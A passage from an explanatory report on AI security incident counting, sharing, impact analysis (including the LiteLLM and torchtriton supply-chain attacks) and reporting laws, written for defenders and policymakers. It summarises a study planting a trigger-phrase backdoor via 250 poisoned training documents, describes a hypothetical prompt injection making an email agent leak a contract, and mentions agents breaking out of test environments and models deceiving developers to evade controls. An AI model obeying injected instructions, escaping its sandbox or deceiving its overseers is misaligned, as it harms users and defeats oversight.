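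The totals also measure different things. In June 2025 the OECD monitor had over 4,500 entries, the AI Risk Database over 2,000, huntr over 1,500 and AIID over 1,000. The other five collections had between 31 and 200 each. The combined total for all nine, more than 9,300, isn't useful because it mixes news events, software flaws and deepfakes. It also counts some cases more than once, since AVID links to entries in AIID and the NVD.

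Totals for the same database can differ. By March 2026, AIID had 1,366 incidents based on 5,499 reports, according to a tracker that Krawczyk and colleagues cite, so mistaking reports for incidents would overstate the number of incidents about fourfold. For AVID, Bieringer and colleagues gave 53 entries in 2025, while Krawczyk and colleagues later counted 50. The two teams may have counted different pages, since AVID probably did not shrink.

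Attacks on models make incidents even harder to count, because they can happen one query at a time. If an attacker sends 10,000 emails with hidden instructions to users of Courier, one analyst might record a single campaign and another might record each leak separately. A count is therefore of little use without a definition of what counts as one incident.

### Arguments for and against confidential sharing

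Companies may be more willing to describe an incident if only a trusted group sees the description. On 4 August 2026, members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance proposed such a group, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, notify anyone affected and analyse the causes together. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, argues that companies now investigate such incidents internally and do not share the lessons.

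Near misses are the best argument for confidential reporting. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that breaches make headlines, whereas an agent that "probes a boundary and fails never gets published". Other companies with similar agents could learn from the attempt, but the company that saw it has little reason to publicize an embarrassment that harmed nobody.

Companies also worry about revealing their models and data. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that a company could identify the cause of an incident and demonstrate it on an independent public model. For example, if a certain string makes a private model repeat its training data, other developers could test the same kind of string on their own models. This depends on finding the right cause, which they admit may be hard or impossible. They also propose "disclosure datasets" of harmful inputs, which organisations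 would collect and publish in batches to give developers time to prepare.

The main objection to confidential sharing is that people outside the group cannot check the reports or act on them. Courier's customers might remain exposed while its competitors learned about the leak. A company could also tell only the group and then claim to have disclosed the problem. Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often waited weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had found the incidents. Such companies might tell a confidential group sooner, but outsiders would have no way to know whether they had.

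The SAFE draft addresses part of this objection. It proposes independent governance, so that no single supplier controls the findings, and publication of tests, detection rules and guidance where appropriate. Readers could then learn from an incident without knowing whose it was. Confidential sharing is easiest to defend when the cause is made public, even if publication is delayed or names are withheld.

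### The proposed US centre

The US government has been planning its own channel since July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Existing ISACs each collect and share threat information within one sector, such as finance or health care. The AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies would use it to share threat information with each other and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses.

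Progress on the AI-ISAC has been slow. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo was still going through the government and that he knew of no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that officials wanted to avoid duplicating private groups and were still weighing how much industry should lead. Andersen also hoped to make the centre good enough that companies would not feel the need for a separate group. Six months later, the NVIDIA alliance proposed SAFE. By mid-November there was no sign that the AI-ISAC had opened.

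Palo Alto Networks supports the centre and argues that building on existing cybersecurity systems is the fastest way to get new standards adopted. The government has meanwhile opened a different channel, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the clearinghouse helps to validate and fix software vulnerabilities that AI tools discover, and discloses them through the CERT/CC's VINCE platform. It therefore covers flaws in software of all kinds, but a laboratory whose model had been stolen would still need to report the theft elsewhere.

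Legal risk may determine how much companies share with these bodies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange threat information, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* reports that 35 trade associations asked Congress in November for a ten-year renewal through the annual defence bill, on which the House and Senate had not yet agreed. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter of a separate federal council for critical infrastructure omits the liability protection that the council's predecessor gave participants, which had made executives more willing to discuss incidents in a group.

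It is also unclear who in government would lead. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that CISA was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. Experts cited in the article thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Ten days later, the task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and ways for infrastructure operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences.

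## How to establish what an incident affected

An incident report is of little use to a regulator, a customer or a sharing group until it states what the attacker got. Investigators establish this through impact analysis, which covers who and what the incident affected, how badly, and how certain the answers are. A CVSS score can't replace this analysis because it rates the flaw, not what the attacker did with it.

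In the earlier example of an invented medical laboratory, a technician loaded a malicious model file with Larder 2.1, and code hidden in the file sent the patient database password to an attacker.

### From the time window to the conclusion

The laboratory first sets a time window. Suppose the technician opened the file at 09:12 on 3 March, colleagues noticed an odd login on 9 March, and they changed the password at 15:00 on 10 March. The window runs until the password change, because the stolen password worked until then. If a time is uncertain, investigators should begin with the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end, and narrow the window only when they have evidence.

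Next, the staff list everything the attacker could have reached in that window, even if nothing suggests the attacker was interested in it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) offers a reasonable checklist, sorting the assets of a machine-learning system into five levels: data (including passwords, datasets and models), software, storage, computers and networks. Credentials should come first because each one can give access to more assets. The technician's computer, for instance, also held a key to the cloud account where the laboratory keeps its diagnostic model.

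The staff then distinguish what the attacker actually accessed from what the attacker could have accessed. The database logs every query, and the log shows that the stolen login opened 412 of the 60,000 patient records, so the staff can rule out access to the rest through this login. The cloud account logged sign-ins but not file reads, so nobody can tell whether the attacker copied the model. Finding no evidence of access is reassuring only if the log would have recorded the access and the attacker could not have edited the log.

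If the attacker could change something as well as read it, the staff also have to trace what depended on it. The cloud key allowed changes to the diagnostic model, so every diagnosis that has relied on it since 3 March is in doubt until somebody shows that the model file is intact.

The laboratory can estimate the harm only after that. Krawczyk and colleagues describe a taxonomy from the research centre CSET, under which an AI harm needs somebody who suffered it, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link to that system's behaviour. A missed tumour caused by a tampered model would meet all four conditions. The theft of 412 patient records would not meet the last, because the model's behaviour played no part in it. A laboratory that counted only AI harms would therefore leave out the theft, even though it may be the worse outcome for the patients.

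Finally, each finding needs a confidence level and a note of missing evidence. Four levels are enough for most purposes: confirmed, probable, possible and ruled out. The laboratory would write "confirmed" for the 412 records and "possible" for the copied model, and add that the cloud account had no record of file reads. Legal deadlines for notification may arrive before the analysis is complete, so "possible" will often be the most common rating in the first version.

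The staff rarely complete the steps just once and in order. If they find a second stolen key, they have to revisit the list of what the attacker could reach, and perhaps the time window too.

### Evidence and response for each kind of asset

The first three rows of this table apply to any computer system, and the rest are specific to machine learning or at least take an unusual form there.

| Asset | Evidence that would settle the question | Response |
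|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and tokens | Login records for each one, including failed attempts | Revoke them all, issue new ones and check what the old ones opened |
| Customer data | Database query logs and records of outgoing traffic | Close the route and notify the people concerned |
| Availability | Uptime and error records | Restore the service and tell users which hours they lost |
| Model weights | Storage access logs, the volume of outgoing data, and query logs if the attacker may have extracted the model | Revoke access and notify the model's owner |
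| Training data | Data lineage and an earlier snapshot | Roll back the data and retrain models that used the altered version |
| Model files | The file's hash, compared with a trusted one | Restore the good file, restart the server and re-examine its outputs |
| Prompts and logs | Access records for the place where the logs are, and a search of the logs for secrets | Replace any secrets found and notify the users |
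| Retrieval store | The change history of its documents and a record of which ones each answer used | Remove the bad documents, rebuild the index and review the answers |
| Computing time | Bills, job lists and usage per key | Stop the jobs and revoke the keys |
| An agent's actions | Tool-call records, matched with the logs of the systems it acted on | Withdraw permissions, undo what is reversible and notify recipients |

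Network records can sometimes rule out the theft of weights even when the storage system kept no log. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total. An intruder had access for 40 minutes over a connection that carries at most 100 megabits per second, so at most 30 gigabytes could have left. Even a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter would take 35 gigabytes, so a complete theft is very unlikely. If the intruder had stayed for a day, this calculation could not rule out theft. The owner cannot recall copied weights, or invalidate them as they could a stolen password.

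In practice, any change to a file produces a different hash, or digital fingerprint. The laboratory should compare the model's hash with one it stored where the attacker could not alter it, because an intruder who can replace a model can often replace the hashes stored beside it. A match shows that the file is intact today, but not which file the server was using last week, since an attacker could have swapped in a tampered model and later restored the original.

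Data lineage is the record of where each item in a dataset came from, who added or changed it, and which models trained on it. Without this record, staff may know that somebody altered the data but not which models to withdraw.

Many applications also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the application searches for relevant passages to pass to the model. One poisoned document can affect answers within minutes of being added. This is easier to repair than poisoned training data, because deleting the document keeps it out of future answers without any retraining. But people may already have acted on earlier answers, and investigators can identify the affected ones only if there is a record of which documents went into each answer.

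An agent's actions are hard to reconstruct because the agent normally uses its user's permissions. If Courier, the invented email assistant, follows a hidden instruction and sends a contract to a stranger, the mail server records an ordinary message from the user. The tool-call record, which lists each request the agent made to another program, shows that Courier sent the message and what text it had just read. Investigators need the mail server's record to confirm that the contract was sent and the tool-call record to find out why. Courier's own explanation is poor evidence, because a language model can produce a convincing account of something that never happened.

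### Why a small change to training data cannot be dismissed

Suppose an attacker changed 250 of the ten million documents that a company uses to train a language model. A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that this might affect the model, even though it is only 0.0025% of the documents.

The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were given proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a string of random word fragments. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

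The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In these experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data, so larger models did not require more.

The study's backdoor produced gibberish, a crude effect that is easy to measure. A backdoor that disables a model's safeguards or plants errors in the code it writes may need more documents. The largest model tested was small by current commercial standards. Attackers also have to get their documents past any filtering the developer does, and the further training that most models receive before release may weaken a backdoor. Another attack could need more or fewer than 250 documents, so that figure is not a safety threshold.

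Even so, the result shows that reading a random sample is a poor way to check for altered data. If the company reads 10,000 of its ten million documents, the chance that the sample includes even one of the 250 is about 22%, and the reader would still have to recognise it. Comparing the hash of every document with a snapshot from before the attack would find all 250. Testing the finished model is also weak evidence, because the company may not know which trigger to try. If the company has no snapshot and no lineage, it should report that it cannot rule out a backdoor. The safest response is to retrain from data that it trusts, but if that costs more than the model is worth, the company can restrict what the model can do instead.

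### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program switch between different companies' language models. It often runs in an environment that holds the API keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI.

LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran whenever it built a new version (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026; Dholakia and Jaff, *Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers had redirected a Trivy component to a malicious release five days earlier. LiteLLM's build process did not specify which version of Trivy to use. It also kept permanent publishing keys where every build step could read them, so a compromised scanner could pass those keys to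 the attackers.

The malicious packages searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to remote servers), tokens for Kubernetes (software that manages groups of servers) and environment variables (settings that often contain secrets). They encrypted what they found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

#### The disputed time window

The published accounts agree that the first upload came at 10:39 UTC but not on when the danger ended.

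| Account | End of the window | Length |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's estimate | PyPI's quarantine | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch's analysis | Quarantine at 11:25 | 46 minutes |
| PyPI's report | Quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| LiteLLM's advice to users | 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages | 5 hours 21 minutes |

FutureSearch, the company whose engineer Callum McMahon raised the alarm, published a transcript of the investigation as *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026). In it, McMahon downloads the malicious version from PyPI at 11:58 to confirm that it is still there, and emails PyPI in the same minute. This contradicts FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which gives the quarantine time as 11:25. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58, counting from 10:39.

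PyPI's time for the quarantine, about 13:11, is the most credible because PyPI operates the index and an independent log supports its timeline. A company that searched only the first 40 minutes of its records would have missed nearly two hours in which its machines could have installed the malware. Following the maintainers' advice to check everything up to 16:00 was safer than relying on their estimate.

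#### What one investigation could and could not establish

A single victim may be able to prove little, as McMahon's case shows. His code editor, Cursor, started a tool that depended on LiteLLM, and this downloaded version 1.82.8 six minutes after it was uploaded. A bug in the malware made it launch copies of itself until about 11,000 processes had frozen his laptop. He forced the laptop to shut down at 11:09.

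The AI assistant he used to investigate first concluded that the processes were not malware. It later found the malicious file, along with an empty file where the malware had begun to install itself permanently. A check of the company's Kubernetes cluster found no sign that it had spread there. But the laptop had held SSH keys, cloud credentials and passwords, and the forced shutdown had prevented the system from recording a diagnosis. No evidence showed whether the secrets had left the machine before it froze. Access to them was therefore possible or probable but not confirmed, and the right response was to replace them all.

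McMahon's project used an old, safe version of LiteLLM, so checking only that project would have made the laptop look unaffected. LiteLLM's suggested command, `pip show litellm`, has the same limitation because it inspects only one Python installation at a time. Datadog Security Labs advised assuming that all credentials were exposed on every machine or build job that had installed the malicious versions. It also advised looking for persistent malware, outgoing traffic and Kubernetes activity as well as the package itself.

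Installing a compromised package does not always run its malicious code. According to FutureSearch, the code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the component that passes requests to the models. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes whenever it starts. The installer, pip, is already running when it adds this file, so the code would normally wait until Python next started, although PyPI writes that the malware ran on installation. On most machines Python would start again soon, but on a temporary build machine it might never do so. One machine can also download a package several times. FutureSearch inferred that each of the 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 was a separate environment where the malware had run, but the figure is better read as a count of downloads that could have led to theft.

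FutureSearch also found 2,337 packages that listed LiteLLM as a dependency, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Those packages could have brought in the malware, but the figure doesn't show how many did. It also leaves out indirect dependencies, so it is not an upper limit.

#### What the maintainers could not know

LiteLLM's maintainers compared earlier packages with the public source code and, with the outside firm Veria Labs, found no sign of compromise in the last 20 versions. They could also rule out some users, including those of LiteLLM's cloud service and its official Docker image, which contained a fixed, safe version. But they could not see other people's machines, so they could not tell who had run the malware, which secrets it had found, or whether anyone had used those secrets.

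Part of the answer came five months later, from the thieves' own files. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company CloudSEK had obtained a dataset built from about 434,000 captured files, with potential exposure at more than 2,500 organisations, but stressed that these totals were not a count of victims. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a similar archive and found 433,909 files linked to 2,488 business domains. Of these files, 118,829 were captured from automated build machines.

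Other outlets changed the meaning of the numbers when they repeated them. TechRadar wrote that CloudSEK's figures indicated 434,000 compromised build pipelines, which is almost exactly the number of files. But one pipeline can produce many files, and by Hudson Rock's count most of the files were not build captures. More usefully, TechRadar also reported that the researcher Kevin Beaumont had tested some of the stolen keys and found they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

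Replacing keys one at a time can also expose the new keys. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua, the company behind Trivy, on an earlier intrusion at the company. Aqua had replaced its credentials over a few days without revoking all the old ones at once, so an attacker with one working token could have used it to collect the new secrets as they appeared.

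The harm also extended beyond LiteLLM's users. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported that Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed an incident and described itself as one of thousands of affected firms. The Next Web (2026) reported a class action affecting more than 40,000 people and an indefinite pause in Meta's work with Mercor. It also said, citing WIRED, that the thieves may have learned how several AI developers train their models. Knowing that Mercor downloaded a package is not enough to confirm or rule out that possible loss.

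#### The second compromise

In October 2026 attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) gives separate exposure windows for PyPI (11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October) and for the Docker images (11:46 to 14:20). The March attack had not affected users of the official Docker image, so anyone who reused the March checklist would have wrongly cleared machines that used the affected images.

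LiteLLM found that the attacker had used one hijacked account to delete records of the release process, which left investigators with fewer logs. The company at first suspected that the attacker had entered its internal systems through a recently patched vulnerability. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company's later analysis identified a different cause, a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May and never revoked. The company had called its first explanation a suspicion, so it did not have to retract a firm claim.

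The incident also involved two of the assets in the table. LiteLLM believes the attacker took access tokens from the logs of its internal LiteLLM server, and the company had seen the programming assistant Claude Code include such tokens in text that a server might log. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. A company checking whether someone stole its computing time should therefore search for unfamiliar requests to list or test models, which may appear before any unusual bill.

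### An earlier case: torchtriton, December 2022

The same distinctions mattered in an incident more than three years earlier. PyTorch (2022) warned people who had used pip to install its nightly build, an experimental version released daily, on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022. The build depended on a package called torchtriton. An attacker had registered that name on PyPI, and pip installed the attacker's malicious package from there instead of the genuine one from PyTorch's own index.

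According to Bitdefender, the malicious program could read SSH keys, environment variables and the first 1,000 files in a user's home folder. It sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses, so a company that monitored only web traffic could have missed the theft. A reply in *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, explained that the program ran only when code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. Many people who installed it may therefore have had no data stolen.

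According to Wiz (2022), the uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted all the data. Victims could not check either claim, so anyone whose keys were on a machine where the program had run still needed to replace them.

### An invented example: 10,000 downloads

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in March, and Wiz put the October figure at about 49,000. As with Ultralytics, neither number is a count of victims, and the number of downloads can differ greatly from the number of victims.

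Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious version of Larder that stays available for two hours, and the index records 10,000 downloads of it. An investigator with complete information could divide these downloads as follows, with no organisation in more than one row.

| Downloaded by | Downloads | Organisations | Organisations that lost secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors and malware scanners | 2,500 | 30 | 0 |
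| Automated build jobs | 6,900 | 60 | 22 |
| Employees' computers | 599 | 240 | 150 |
| One company's internal package server | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 331 | 173 |

The mirrors and scanners copied the file without running it. The build jobs downloaded it repeatedly, so 60 organisations account for most of the index's download count. Some builds held no secrets, and some employees deleted the package before using it. The internal package server downloaded the file once and passed it on to 400 computers, which the index did not count.

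The attacker then uses keys stolen from only nine organisations. One is a payroll company, where the attacker copies the records of 50,000 people. A reporter could therefore cite 10,000 downloads, 331 exposed organisations, 173 thefts, nine further intrusions or 50,000 people affected. Each number is correct only if the reporter states what it counts. The number of people harmed can be higher or lower than the number of downloads.

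### A one-page impact statement

The following form records these quantities separately. An organisation should fill in a first version within hours, number it, and issue a new one whenever a finding changes.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Version | Number, date and time of this statement, its author, and the date of the next update |
| Event | One sentence on what happened and how the organisation found out |
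| Time window | Earliest possible start and latest possible end, in UTC, with the evidence for each; whether any stolen credential still works |
| Systems | Products, versions, model names and hashes, including copies inside other products |
| Dependents | Models, applications, decisions and customers that relied on anything the attacker could have changed |
| Harm | Harm that has occurred, then harm that could still occur; count people, organisations, machines and records separately |
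| Missing evidence | Each gap, the reason for it (no logging, deleted logs, somebody else's system), and who might be able to fill it |
| Done so far | Credentials revoked, data rolled back, models retrained or withdrawn, people notified, with times |
| What recipients should do | Specific checks and actions, and how to get help |

One row goes below it for each asset on the list of what the attacker could reach. The rows here are examples to overwrite, filled in with the invented laboratory's findings.

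| Asset | Could the attacker reach it? | Did the attacker reach it? | Confidence | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Yes, all 60,000 | Yes, 412 | Confirmed | Complete query log | Notify the 412 patients |
| Cloud key | Yes | Unknown | Possible | Key was on the technician's computer; login records still under review | Revoke it today |
| Model weights | Yes, through the cloud key | Unknown | Possible | No record of file reads; network records requested | Tell the model's owner |
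| Model file | Yes, with permission to change it | File on disk unchanged | Tampering possible | Hash matches the offline copy; no record of which file the server loaded | Restart from the trusted copy; recheck diagnoses made since 3 March |

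## When the law requires a report

The medical laboratory in the earlier example can choose whether to publish its impact statement. But if it is in the European Union, it must tell the data protection authority about the 412 patient records, normally within 72 hours. Other laws place duties on the company that made the vulnerable software or trained the model. Several organisations may therefore have to report the same attack, each to a different authority and by a different deadline.

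### Who reports what, and how fast

This table lists the main duties as of December 2026. Most deadlines start when the organisation learns of the event, which may be months after it happened.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer of a digital product | Actively exploited vulnerability in the product | National response team and ENISA | Early warning in 24 hours, full notification in 72; final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
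| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer of a digital product | Severe incident affecting the product's security | National response team and ENISA | Early warning in 24 hours, full notification in 72; final report within a month of the full notification | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Applies |
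| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Organisation that decides how the data are used | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours where feasible for the authority; "without undue delay" for the people | Applies |
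| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Safety incident as the Act defines it | State office for AI oversight | 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| US CIRCIA rule (proposed) | Critical-infrastructure operator | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a payment | Not in effect |

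### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", mostly hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Its reporting duties began more than a year before its technical requirements, which start in December 2027 (Ireland's NCSC, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission, according to the legal text in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*. A researcher's demonstration on her own machine doesn't meet this test. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an academic analysis of the Act, compares the term with the American "known exploited vulnerabilities". A flaw needs a CVE ID to enter CISA's catalogue of these, but the European definition doesn't mention one,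 so a manufacturer may have to report a flaw that has no CVE record.

An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. It is also severe if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's systems. If attackers hijacked a commercial supplier's build process, as they did with LiteLLM's, the supplier would have to report it even if the product's own code had no flaw.

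The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page explains that a manufacturer reports once, through a platform run by ENISA. The report goes to the response team in the country of the manufacturer's main establishment and normally to ENISA at the same time. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available.

According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the deadlines for the two final reports start at different points. For a vulnerability, the 14 days begin only when a fix or mitigation exists. If the supplier of an installed email assistant can't fix prompt injection but adds a consent check, the check would probably start the 14 days.

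The reporting duty extends to products a manufacturer no longer supports, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's guide *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). But the manufacturer has to report only what it knows, and need not search its old products for exploited flaws.

The Act covers remote processing that a product needs to work, but a chatbot that people use only through a website may fall outside it. NIS2, a separate EU directive, has reporting rules for some cloud and other service providers. The Act also treats open-source foundations differently from manufacturers. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says that such "stewards" will use the platform once their obligations apply, and most of the Act's remaining provisions apply from 11 December 2027. The foundation behind Larder therefore has no duty to report yet, but a company that sells a photo app containing Larder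 must report if attackers exploit the flaw in its app.

### The AI Act and personal data

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", which is open to interpretation. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

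The Code of Practice for these models, which companies can choose to sign, replaces the phrase with specific deadlines. The first report is due within two days if the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines are counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

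The Code explicitly counts the copying of model weights as a cybersecurity breach. The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that the theft of weights alone causes none of these harms.

Article 73 uses the same definition for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers have no Article 73 deadline to meet yet, because the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

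The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has no breach rules specific to AI, but its general rules cover an AI assistant that leaks customers' files. It is less clear whether stealing a model's weights counts as a personal data breach. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If outsiders could extract people's details from the stolen copy, the model's owner may have to notify the data protection authority, even if the thief never accessed a customer database.

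### California, New York and the federal rule

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by a training threshold of 10^26 operations. Its "critical safety incidents" include unauthorised access to weights, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. They also include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The only type that can occur before anybody is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

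New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Its final version otherwise follows California's law closely, so a theft of model weights that injures nobody would probably not require a report in New York either.

The federal rule would reach far more organisations, though only a few of them train large models. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires CISA to write rules for companies in 16 sectors. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites CISA's estimate that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 entities. CISA held more consultations in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026) and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident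 Reporting Form* (2026), the rule was still under review on 11 November, with no effective date. Until it takes effect, companies outside government can report to CISA voluntarily, on a form that CISA expanded in November to make related attacks easier to spot.

National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date. An incident would have to be substantial to require a report, for example a large loss of confidentiality or a serious disruption of operations. A hospital that lost its diagnostic model to ransomware would probably have to report it, but one that merely found Larder 2.1 on its computers would not.

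### A worked example: stolen weights

Suppose a company called Tern has trained a general-purpose model with systemic risk and signed the Code of Practice. It runs the model on Hatch, a commercial model server that another company sells in the EU. On 20 November 2026 an intruder exploits an unknown flaw in Hatch and copies Tern's weights. Nobody notices the intrusion, so no reporting deadline starts to run.

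| Time (UTC) | What happens | Clock that starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December, 15:00 | Tern confirms that someone copied the weights | Code of Practice, five days | 7 December: first report to the AI Office |
| 7 December, 10:00 | Tern sends Hatch's maker evidence of the attack | Cyber Resilience Act, 24 and 72 hours | 8 December, 10:00: early warning; 10 December, 10:00: full notification |
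| 8 December, 14:00 | Tern finds that the intruder also read European users' chats | GDPR, 72 hours | 11 December, 14:00: notice to the data protection authority |
| 14 December | Hatch's maker releases a fix | Cyber Resilience Act, 14 days | 28 December: final report on the vulnerability |

The GDPR reporting period may have started earlier. If somebody could extract personal data from the weights themselves, Tern arguably knew of a breach on 2 December and had until 5 December to report it.

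Tern waited five days before it contacted Hatch's maker. None of the laws in the table set Tern a deadline, because it was a customer, not the manufacturer. During those days the maker had no evidence to report, and Hatch's other customers remained exposed. Their protection depended on Tern voluntarily following coordinated disclosure.

In the United States, the same theft might require no report under the three laws in the table. Nobody has died or been injured, New York's law has not taken effect and the CIRCIA rule is unfinished. If someone used the stolen model in an attack that injured people in February, Tern would have 15 days after discovering this to tell California, and probably 72 hours to tell New York. Older rules could still apply to the theft. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* mentions the 72-hour limit for cleared defence contractors and the Securities and Exchange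 Commission's four-day limit for listed companies. The four days are business days, counted from when the company decides that the incident is material to investors.

### What can go unreported

If a researcher had found the flaw in Hatch before the intruder did, the maker would have had no duty to report it to the authorities, however serious it was, because nobody would have exploited it yet. The same would have been true of EchoLeak, the flaw that Aim Labs found in Microsoft's Copilot, unless someone had used it in an attack. The Cyber Resilience Act allows anybody to report vulnerabilities and near misses voluntarily, and Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering a voluntary report when it is unclear how to classify an event.

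If the law required a report of every flaw discovered, authorities would receive tens of thousands of reports a year, too many to read carefully, and each report would give more people access to an unfixed flaw. But if the law requires a report only when a flaw has been exploited, a supplier that keeps poor logs, or whose customers do, will seldom have to report an attack because it will seldom have reliable evidence of one.

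Most mandatory reports also stay out of public view. California exempts them from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information each year. ENISA adds a reported vulnerability to the EU's public database only after a fix or mitigation exists and the manufacturer agrees. The manufacturer must still inform affected users, and the GDPR requires notice to people at high risk. A user may therefore learn about an incident that never appears in any public collection researchers rely on.

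### The Medicare portal

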